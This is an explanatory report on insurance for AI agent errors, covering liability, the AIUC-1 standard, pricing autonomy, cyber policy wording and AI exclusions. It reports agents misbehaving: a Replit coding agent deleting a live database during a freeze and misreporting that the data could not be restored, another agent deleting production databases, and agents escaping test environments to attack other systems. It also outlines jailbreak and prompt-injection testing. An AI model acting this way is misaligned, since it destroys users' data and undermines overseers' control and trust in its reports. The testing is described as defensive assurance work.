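# Insurance for AI agent errors, and whether it makes companies more careful about autonomy

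## How an AI agent's mistake becomes an insurance loss

Insurance for AI agent errors pays a business when an AI system that works with some independence makes a costly mistake. Some insurers and start-ups have sold it since 2024, while others have begun to exclude AI from the ordinary policies businesses already have. Part of the interest in this insurance comes from the hope that it will improve safety. A company whose AI system fails in public may tighten its controls for a few weeks and then relax. But premiums are due every year, and if they depend on how much the system may do alone, the company has a lasting reason to keep a person involved. Whether this works depends first on who bears the losses and what an insurer can charge for.

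*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes a high-level instruction in ordinary language, forms a plan and then acts in the world with little or no human oversight. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, but the definition is still usable. The company that puts an agent to work is its deployer, which is often not the firm that built the agent or the underlying model.

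Autonomy means how much an agent may do, and how irreversibly, before a person must approve. For example, an online shop might have an agent read complaints, look up orders and draft refunds for a clerk to approve or reject, or it might let the agent send the money itself. The agent may make as many mistakes either way, but in the second arrangement a mistaken refund is paid before a clerk can stop it. The shop chooses between the two, usually by changing a permission in the software.

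### Three incidents

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The reply indicated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the difference and did not get it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was, so the case is better evidence of who is liable for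 an automated statement than of how modern AI fails. The award was also too small for a large company to claim on its insurance.

The second incident involved an agent in the full sense. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore it. He recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company would "refund him for the trouble", according to NDTV (2025). The refund must have been small, since Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* put Lemkin's spending at $607.70 on top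 of a $25 monthly plan. Replit also started to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and began working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code. Both changes limit the agent's autonomy, and none of the three accounts mentions an insurer.

The largest claim comes from a company that was not using the AI system. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, discovered on 2 September 2024 that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely described it as the target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Google's summary listed four sources, but according to the company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), none of them reported such a lawsuit and two did not mention the company. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the company could document $388,000 in cancelled contracts, including one for $150,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's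 *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a law blog post, puts the sums claimed much higher, at $24.7 million for 2024 alone and, in a later estimate, $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had tried to move it too late. The ruling did not decide whether Google owes anything.

The gap between $388,000 and $210 million is a problem for an insurer, which must guess what a court would award. Courts have so far ruled differently on false statements by AI systems. A Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist who read the false statement had not believed it. In July 2026, Google failed to get a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's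 AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Own loss, liability, and what the contracts leave behind

Lemkin lost his own data and time, whereas Air Canada was liable to someone its system had misled. Insurers cover these separately, as first-party and third-party losses, but a single mistake can cause both. If the deleted records had belonged to SaaStr's clients, Lemkin would have had to rebuild the database and might also have faced lawsuits from them. Google's exposure to Wolf River is purely a liability, while the cancelled contracts are Wolf River's own loss, which it is trying to recover from Google.

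The law and the deployer's contracts with its suppliers determine who bears the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in the EU the deployer is responsible for acts within the scope it configured for the agent. It says American courts would reach a similar result by analogy with the rules on human representatives, though there the scope depends heavily on the facts of each case. If that is right, each permission a deployer adds widens the range of acts it may have to pay for. People harmed by an AI product may in some places also be able to claim against its maker. A recent EU directive applies strict product liability to software and AI, so victims need not prove carelessness. American law has not settled whether AI is a product or a service.

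Contracts, however, tend to shift responsibility away from the maker. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and finds that they consistently give users rights in what the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Replit's terms, in a version dated a few weeks after the database incident, disclaim liability for the accuracy of content on the service and require users to cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of it. Nothing in the clauses Treude quotes would have obliged Masad to refund anyone. Consumers get similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studies six chatbot services and finds that all of them disclaim any assurance of quality, for paying users as well as free ones.

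Anthropic and OpenAI both cap their liability to business customers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms that, with some exceptions, limits either side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's business terms set the limit at twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater (ConductAtlas, 2026). So a deployer that spent $20,000 on a model in a year and lost $2 million through an agent running on it could normally recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. Agents also work through other firms' tools, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* disclaim responsibility for third-party features that a customer chooses to use. Treude describes one provision that rewards caution, in which OpenAI offers some enterprise customers protection against claims over its models' output,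 but not if they have disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

Most of the loss therefore stays with the company that sets the agent's permissions, which gives it a reason to set them carefully. Insurance then transfers the covered part of that loss to the insurer.

### What an insurer sells

An insurance customer pays a small, known amount, called the premium, and the insurer agrees to pay for certain kinds of large, uncertain loss. The deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays first. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sub-limit is a lower limit for one kind of loss. An exclusion removes coverage for a kind of loss. Insurers write many sub-limits and exclusions as endorsements, which are attachments that add to a standard policy or take something away from it.

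Suppose the shop's refund agent wrongly pays out $400,000 over a weekend, under a policy with a $50,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and a $250,000 sub-limit for AI errors. The insurer pays the full $250,000 sub-limit and the shop bears the remaining $150,000. Real sub-limits can be tighter. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes cyber programmes with a headline limit of $5 million that might pay $500,000 on an AI claim.

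Policies commonly run for a year. At renewal the insurer repeats its underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover the customer, on what terms and at what price. This is its regular chance to respond to a year of heavy losses or to a change in what the customer's agents are allowed to do. Between renewals the price normally stays the same, even though the customer can expand an agent's permissions in minutes.

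Hardly any business has bought a policy with AI agents in mind, so a loss today usually has to find a home in one of four older kinds:

- **Cyber** policies respond to data breaches, attacks on computer systems and some kinds of online fraud. A deleted database looks like a natural fit, but the wording tends to assume an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the live databases of the firm PocketOS in nine seconds. The Infosecurity Magazine piece doubts that a loss of that kind, with no attacker anywhere, would trigger the cover.
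- **General liability** policies pay for injury and property damage to others, and for advertising injury, which takes in defamation. Wolf River's claim is of this type.
- **Errors and omissions** policies pay when faulty professional work or technology costs a client money. Bad advice from a chatbot comes closest to this.
- **Directors and officers** policies protect managers against claims over how they ran the company, for instance a shareholder suit over what they told investors about their AI.

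Which policy responds depends less on the technology than on how the injured party frames the complaint, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick. One hiring tool could produce a discrimination claim under an employment policy and a software-defect claim under an errors and omissions policy. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither names nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues think that the vast majority of AI agent risk is still covered this way, at no charge, though insurers have begun to end this cover. Silent cover weakens the hope that insurance will make companies more careful, because an insurer that has not asked about an agent cannot base its price on what the agent is allowed to do.

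### When a premium acts as a price signal

Once insured, a shop has less to lose from its refund agent's mistakes, and so less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually address it with a deductible, which leaves the shop with part of every loss. A second problem, adverse selection, starts before the sale. Shops that know their agents are unreliable are the most eager to buy insurance, and an insurer that can't identify them must charge everyone a price based on the average risk. Careful shops find that price too high and leave, so the remaining customers are riskier on average. Insurers use questionnaires, tests and audits to try to tell careful shops from risky ones.

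Care also differs from activity. The care level is how carefully a company does something, such as whether a shop tests its agent, logs its payments and has a clerk check large refunds. The activity level is how much of it the company does. A shop that tests its agent thoroughly can still double its expected losses by giving the agent twice as many refunds to handle. Removing the clerk gives the agent more autonomy, which lowers the care taken with each payment and also allows more automated payments, because the clerk's time no longer limits their number.

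A hypothetical agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, at an average loss of $60 per error. If it issues refunds itself, the expected loss is 500 × $60, or $30,000 a year. If it only drafts them and a clerk catches nine in ten errors, the expected loss is $3,000. An insurer that knew which arrangement the company used and priced the risk exactly would charge $27,000 more a year for the agent that issues refunds itself.

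The shop might pay the difference and drop the clerk anyway, because at a minute per request and $25 an hour, checking everything costs about $41,700 a year, well above the saving. But suppose 1,000 of the requests are for more than $500 and account for half of the expected loss. Reviewing only those takes about 17 hours, costs about $420, and cuts the expected loss by $13,500. With an accurate premium, the shop keeps the clerk for large refunds and lets the agent handle the small ones, which seems reasonable.

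An insurance premium puts a price on an agent's autonomy only if it rises when the agent is allowed to do more unsupervised and falls when the company adds a check. To change the company's behavior, the difference in premium must also exceed the cost of the check, and someone who controls the agent's permissions must notice it. An increase caused by market-wide worry about AI or by the company's growth does not put a price on autonomy, however large it is.

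Even a premium that exactly reflects the risk has a limited effect. An uninsured shop already bears the whole $27,000 difference, so exact pricing only restores the incentive for care that insurance removed. The insurer adds to that incentive where it judges the risk better than the shop does, or where the shop could not have paid for a very large loss and so had little reason to worry about one. If the insurer bases the premium on annual revenue instead, the shop pays the same with or without the clerk, and has less reason to keep one than an uninsured shop does.

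## Cover sold for AI errors and agent actions since 2024, and the checks attached to it

A company that does not want to rely on silent cover can buy affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI losses. Insurers and start-ups now sell several forms of it, which differ in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays and in how much the insurer learns about the agent before issuing the policy.

### What the policies pay for

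The simplest form of cover is a performance guarantee. A vendor promises that its model will meet a measurable standard, such as reading 95% of invoices correctly, and the insurer pays if the model falls short. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sells this type of cover as aiSure. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a report by Reuters journalists, mentions aiSure alongside products from the start-up Armilla AI and the insurer AXA XL. These products pay for underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringements.

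A guarantee of average performance suits a model that makes thousands of similar predictions, but it fits agents badly. A coding agent that fails at ten of 10,000 tasks has a 99.9% success rate, well above most guarantees, even if one of those failures was deleting a live database. The size of that loss depends on what the agent had permission to delete, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

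Standalone liability policies pay for the losses an AI error causes, not for a drop in accuracy. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks, launched AI liability policies in 2025, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC would offer a safety standard, audits against it and liability cover as one package, priced according to how safe the audited system is. The article's examples of agent errors were a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information.

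AIUC's cover has since grown to include what an AI agent does as well as what it says. Why You Should Join lists false answers, data leaks, reputational harm, intellectual property claims and "tool/action failures" such as incorrect refunds or purchases. Tool and action failures depend most directly on autonomy. AIUC assesses the customer but does not pay the claims, and an established insurer issues the policy. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, place that insurance at Lloyd's.

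Some companies can get cover through a supplier instead. The newsletter reports that Google has arranged AI cover with the insurers Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re for customers of its cloud AI services. Such an arrangement reaches buyers who would never approach a specialist, but a cloud provider knows more about the model a customer runs than about whether anyone checks the model's decisions.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, launched on 13 October 2026 with $10 million in funding and sells insurance together with software that supervises AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), the software lists a company's agents and stops any agent that is about to break the company's rules. It reassesses an agent's risk whenever the company changes the model, the tools or the data. Harbor then insures the risk that remains.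 Jesús Santos, a co-founder, said that assessing agents at a single point in time "seems useless" at the current pace of adoption.

Harbor is designed to address the long gap between annual renewals, but the customer writes the rules it enforces. If a shop's rules let the agent issue any refund under $5,000, Harbor will allow all of them. Harbor might give that agent a high risk score, and the shop would then pay more for the agent's autonomy if the premium rose with the score. The launch report doesn't specify whether it does, and it names no insurer, limit or price.

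The highest advertised limit for this kind of cover is about $50 million, for AIUC's policies, according to the newsletter Why You Should Join. The newsletter promotes the companies it writes about, and an ordinary customer may not be able to get that much. A $50 million limit is far more than the $388,000 in losses that Wolf River Electric could document, but far less than the company's higher estimates of its loss. Trout and colleagues think large companies could have cover in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers first share data and agree on standards.

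Prices are harder to find than limits. Press coverage of the AIUC and Harbor launches includes no premiums, so an outsider cannot check how much less a cautious company pays. The nearest figure is from a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, cited by Trout and colleagues. Over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover of generative AI. That measures demand and doesn't show what an underwriter would charge for an agent that can move money.

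### What a company must do to pass AIUC-1

AIUC sells its cover only for agents that have passed its standard, AIUC-1. It has published more about this standard than insurers usually do about their requirements, so the standard is the best available evidence of what a seller of agent insurance demands. In July 2026 AIUC sent the full list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, in its *Response to Consultation*. The standard's 15 July release has 51 requirements in force, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each requirement has a list of controls, divided into things a company "should" do and things it "may" do.

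Most of the 51 have little to do with autonomy. Many concern how a company stores data, what it tells customers and who signs off on changes. The ones that limit what an agent can do sit mainly in the security and reliability groups:

- The company should restrict the agent to approved services, and raise an alert when it tries to reach others.
- It should limit the agent's access to data that the task needs.
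- It should check each use of a tool before the tool runs, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log the result.
- It may require a person to approve sensitive operations.

AIUC illustrates these controls with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, like the one in the online shop. The company would show an auditor its list of approved tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool use. It would show a human approval step only if it had adopted one, because AIUC treats that step as a supplement. The submission also describes as optional the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the system. An agent can therefore earn the certificate even if nobody reviews its refunds, provided it stays within its transaction limits.

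AIUC's choice should disappoint anyone who hopes insurance will keep people involved, but it is defensible. A cap applies to every transaction, while a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading them. A $500 cap, with larger refunds passed to a clerk, would save the shop as much as the selective review in the earlier example. However, the standard lets the company choose the number, so a $50,000 cap would also qualify.

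Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes four steps to a certificate. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess companies against the standard. Before the steps begin, the company chooses which agents to submit, normally starting with those that make the most decisions alone, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies and safeguards with the requirements and help it fill the gaps. AIUC then tests the system, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence. Schellman estimates four to eight weeks for the whole process. *What is AIUC-1*, by CompliancePoint, a consultancy that helps companies comply with such standards, estimates five to ten weeks for companies that already have some AI governance.

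The tests are adversarial, so testers try to make the agent fail. They use jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent will read). If the agent has tools, they also try to get it to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope. Why You Should Join gives an invented example in which a tester persuades a support agent to issue a full refund against company policy. The vendor then adds policy checks and requires a person to approve high amounts, and AIUC repeats the test until the agent passes.

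This example suggests that a standard could lead companies to add human approval even if it makes approval optional. When a company's agent keeps failing the refund test, having a person approve large payments is often the quickest fix. But the company adds that step to pass the test, so an agent that resists the tester's tricks can pass without a reviewer, however large its payments.

The certificate lasts twelve months, provided the company repeats the technical tests at least every three months. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, on dates it announces in advance. Quarterly tests are more frequent than annual insurance renewals, but companies update their agents more often than that. If, a week after a test, a shop raised its agent's refund cap from $500 to $5,000, the agent could operate under the new cap for almost three months before the next test.

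Between tests, AIUC-1 relies on the company's own procedures. The company should list the changes that need formal approval and name the person responsible for each. AIUC's examples are a new model, a material change to the agent's main instructions, adding or removing guardrails, and changes to the user's workflow. Dropping a clerk from the refund process would probably count as both removing a guardrail and changing the workflow. But the person who approves the change works for the company, and may be the manager who wanted to drop the clerk to save money.

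AIUC does not issue the first certificate until the agent passes its tests. The standard sets no fixed number of days for repairing faults that adversarial testing reveals later, but the company should assign an owner and a timeline according to severity. Whether cover continues while a serious fault remains unrepaired would depend on the policy's terms.

AIUC writes the standard, helps the customer prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificate and arranges the insurance, and it earns money from customers who pass. Outside firms audit the customer's controls. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same role for BSI, the British standards body. According to the podcast notes, insurance gives the tester a stake in getting the answer right. That is clearly true of an insurer that pays the claims, but it is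 true of AIUC only to the extent that high claims reduce its income.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board. It added that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". A weakness in AIUC's test suite would affect every agent it had certified and every policy that an insurer had priced using the results.

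### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, was the first company to buy insurance based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the policy on 11 February 2026. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, and the company said the policy insured these agents and their actions "just like any other employee".

The available descriptions of the policy are narrower than that. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, mentions financial loss from false answers and data leaks. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that provides incorrect information to a customer. These are all errors in what an agent says or discloses, like the Air Canada chatbot's. Neither account makes clear whether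 the insurer would pay if a voice agent cancelled the wrong order or sent money to the wrong person. The announcement refers only to "leading insurers" and gives no coverage limit or price.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which it says confirmed that they were robust enough for business use. It does not say how many tests they failed. The tests average about 417 per category. If an agent failed one attempt in 200 in some category, 417 tests would produce about two failures on average, and none about one time in eight. A failure rate of one in 200 would mean 500 failures a year for a business that handles 100,000 calls.

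Even that comparison makes the tests look like a better guide to losses than they are, because testers try to break the agent, while most callers want something ordinary, such as changing an appointment. The results can help an underwriter judge whether one agent resists attack better than another, but they don't show how often an agent will cost someone money, or how much.

The policy also raises the question of whose agent AIUC tested. ElevenLabs supplies the platform, but its customers decide what their voice agents may do, such as whether an agent can refund a booking or only answer questions about it. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that insurers can now cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. If so, ElevenLabs' certificate supports cover for agents whose permissions ElevenLabs did not choose. A few months later, AIUC warned the Financial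 Stability Board that a supplier's certification does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

ElevenLabs customers can also get their own certification for the agents they build on its platform. ElevenLabs says these agents are up to 75% of the way there because the platform already includes many of the safeguards, and that one customer with an agent for property inquiries finished in four weeks. That customer's certificate is better evidence about autonomy than the platform's because it covers the agent as it operates. But getting certified takes time and money, and the vendor's policy may make it seem unnecessary.

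### What underwriters ask about autonomy, and what the answers change

Insurers have traditionally learned about a customer's technology from a yearly questionnaire, with the answers taken largely on trust. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters of AI agents follow questions about the system's safeguards and the staff's understanding of AI with performance tests and attempts to break the agent.

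In an example from Why You Should Join, AIUC prepares to audit a vendor's support agent, which can open tickets, issue refunds through a payment system and read earlier conversations. AIUC and the vendor list these tools, the data the agent can reach and the decisions it must hand to a person. The list determines what AIUC tests. If the agent could only suggest refunds, there would be little reason to test for unauthorised payments.

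AIUC proposed a more quantitative list to the Financial Stability Board. It suggested that banks record how many kinds of financial action an agent can start, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, the volume and sensitivity of the records it can open, and the time needed to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. These are good measures of the kind of autonomy that affects losses. An agent that can send 1,000 payments an hour of up to $500 each could lose $500,000 if no one notices for an hour. A $50 cap would reduce that to $50,000. But AIUC presented the list as advice for banks and regulators, not as the basis of its premiums.

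The table sets out the main questions about autonomy and what is publicly known about the effect of each answer.

| Question about the agent | What the answer changes | Public evidence of an effect on price or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recommend an action or carry it out? | Which tests apply to it | None |
| Which decisions go to a person? | Whether it passes, if it fails without one | None; human approval is optional in AIUC-1 |
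| Which tools can it use, and up to what amount? | Whether it meets the rules on tool use | Why You Should Join: tighter controls improve limits and deductibles |
| What data can it reach? | How many controls the company must meet | None |
| Has the model, a tool or the data changed? | Harbor measures its risk again | None |

Only the question about tools is reported to affect the terms, and the source is a promotional newsletter that gives no figures. At the launch in 2025, Kvist told Goldman only that systems that pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. The effect on the amount of audit work is better documented. CompliancePoint notes that an internal agent with limited access to data has to meet fewer controls than one that serves customers and handles sensitive information. A company that gives its agent less access therefore saves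 some audit costs, whatever happens to its premium.

The best-documented effect is on whether a company can buy the cover at all. AIUC requires the certificate, and companies with riskier systems must fix the faults before an insurer will cover them. This can be a stronger incentive than a discount, because a vendor whose large customers insist on insurance could lose the sale. But the incentive ends once the system passes. If the shop's agent passes with a $5,000 cap on refunds, the certificate gives the shop no further reason to lower the cap to $500, and only a premium that varied with the cap would.

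The certificate also mainly affects vendors. AIUC's typical customer is a start-up that sells agents to large companies and needs to satisfy their lawyers and security teams. The buyer benefits from having an insured vendor. But the buyer is the one deploying the agent, and it can usually change the agent's permissions without paying more, unless the vendor passes the cost on.

### How cyber insurers are adapting their policies

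Far more companies have cyber insurance than AI insurance. Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 and will reach about $28 billion by 2030. So the wording of the cyber policy will matter more to most deployers than anything AIUC or Harbor sells.

Insurers began to revisit that wording in 2026, partly because of incidents at AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. No one reported damage, but Claims Journal found that insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language to agents.

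The difficulty is again that the cover assumes an intruder, while an agent can cause the same loss with access that the company gave it on purpose. The report describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, said cyber policies would "absolutely" pay for some losses that agents cause, and that the harder cases were those with no conventional attacker. He has a commercial interest in the harder cases because he sells a product for them, but the PocketOS deletion is evidence that they happen.

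Insurers have mostly responded by clarifying how their existing terms apply. QBE treats AI as amplifying ordinary cyber risk. Its cyber policy still pays if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and QBE has added protection for some specific AI exposures. A Beazley spokesperson said customers want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies and that the insurer is developing new cover. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters see the importance of continuing to offer cover for these events.

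This helps a company whose agent lets in a hacker. It does less for a company whose agent works as intended and makes an expensive decision with no attacker involved. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event, and some are discussing exclusions for it. A company that lets its purchasing agent sign contracts up to $1 million adds mostly to this second kind of risk, and a standard cyber policy may neither cover the added risk nor adjust the premium for it.

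QBE's approach also doesn't require a separate price for autonomy. If AI only amplifies familiar risks, an insurer can keep asking about passwords, backups and software updates, and add a few questions about AI. That may be adequate for predicting how often hackers get in, but the insurer would miss the difference between a shop whose agent drafts refunds and one whose agent pays them, because either shop can lose money without being hacked.

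### What a claim would have to establish

Claims that insurers have paid would be the best test of these policies, but sellers have so far described only hypothetical ones. In the example from Why You Should Join, a month after launch, a change to a support agent's refund tool leads it to approve several thousand dollars of unauthorised refunds. The vendor claims under the policy's cover for tool and action failures, and the insurer pays after the deductible. But if the vendor had a $50,000 deductible, like the shop in the earlier example, it would bear the entire loss.

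The insurer would pay only if the refunds went on for longer or the deductible were very small, and a very small deductible does little to reduce moral hazard.

The payout on a larger claim could depend on how the policy counts losses. Insurance Journal reports that Harbor argues for its product on the grounds that an agent repeats a mistake, possibly thousands of times, until someone notices. Suppose the shop's $400,000 of wrong refunds consists of 8,000 payments of $50 each. If the policy treats the weekend's refunds as one loss, the shop pays the $50,000 deductible once and can claim the rest, up to any sub-limit. If it treats each refund as a separate loss, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

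Insurers use an aggregation clause to define when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that writers of AI policies specify what the losses must have in common, such as one faulty update, one model or one wrong instruction. If the clause groups all errors from one cause, the shop pays the deductible once, no matter how long the agent keeps making them. After the first $50,000, the shop has less incentive to install a faster alarm, because the alarm mostly saves the insurer's money until losses exceed the limit and the shop has to cover them again.

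## Exclusions of AI risk from ordinary business policies

Most deployers have bought none of these products. If their agent injures or defames someone, they depend on their existing policies, which until recently did not mention AI. Policyholders' lawyers think this omission favours the buyer. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that a general liability policy should pay for injury or damage involving AI unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion, because AI is "just another cause of loss". The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several kinds of liability policy already cover AI.

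A buyer has to make a claim to find out whether silent cover applies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

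### Why insurers want to end silent cover

Insurers charge nothing for "silent cover", meaning AI losses that a policy covers without mentioning them. Lockton Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS. Few could do so, since they rarely know which customers use AI or for what. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little data on AI use when they underwrite.

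Insurers would learn little about AI risk from their standard questions about computer security. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that no standard security control would have helped in 329 of them.

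Insurers also worry about repeated mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire defective production run, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. Lyons compares silent AI cover with "silent cyber". About twenty years ago, insurers realised they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies without having priced them in. They excluded these losses from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance, and they now seem to be doing the same with AI, but faster.

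### The three standard forms

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO published three exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. Each is an optional endorsement, so an insurer can add it to some customers' policies and not to others.

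General liability policies deal with bodily injury and property damage in one part, Coverage A, and with defamation and other advertising injury in another, Coverage B. The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 reprints the forms, which work as follows:

- **CG 40 47** removes injury, damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI, from both parts.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the Coverage B losses, so the insurer still pays for bodily injury and property damage.
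- **CG 35 08** applies to separate cover for harm from a company's products and finished work, and removes bodily injury and property damage from it.

The forms all define generative AI as any "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based this definition on ones from government sources and the state insurance regulators' association, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", the trade association of independent insurance agents.

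The exclusion's definition of generative AI depends on what a system can produce, not on what a company lets it do. A chatbot that only answers questions about refunds and an agent that issues them can run on the same model, and both are generative AI because that model writes text and code. The exclusion also applies to harm from the system as a whole, so an insurer would not need to show that a payment or a deleted file counts as "content".

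Some definitions in insurers' own forms include autonomous agents, according to presenters at a webinar by Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings with state regulators. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises the webinar, expects lawsuits over the difference between a chatbot that informs people and an agent with broad access to a company's systems. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also considering exclusions for agentic AI. Such exclusions could treat agents differently from chatbots, but one that applied to all agents would treat an agent that only drafts refunds the same as one that pays them.

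### Broader wordings from individual insurers

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has filed a much wider exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", so it can apply even if the policyholder did not use AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies when a company fails to spot AI-made content from a third party. A consultant who unknowingly relied on a subcontractor's AI-written report could lose cover for the resulting claim.

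Other insurers have used similarly broad exclusions. Hamilton Insurance Group has used one for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that Berkley's form excludes 39 of the threats and the ISO forms only three. The ISO count is deliberately cautious because it includes only threats that the wording captures directly. Leung and colleagues expect the ISO forms to exclude more in practice, since a court that read "arising out of" broadly would let insurers refuse many more claims. They worked from public documents, not signed policies or paid claims.

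### What regulators have approved and what insurers use

Most American states require insurers to file new policy forms with the insurance regulator. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage, according to CSIS. Insuraviews reported a lower approval rate of just over 41% for filings between 1 January and 21 April, with fewer than 1% refused. The rest were probably either awaiting a decision or didn't need one, since some states let insurers use a form unless the regulator objects.

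Both figures suggest that regulators rarely reject these exclusions. Insuraviews' presenters said the usual reasons for rejection are overly broad wording, a missing or weak definition of generative AI, clauses that release the insurer from defending the customer, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

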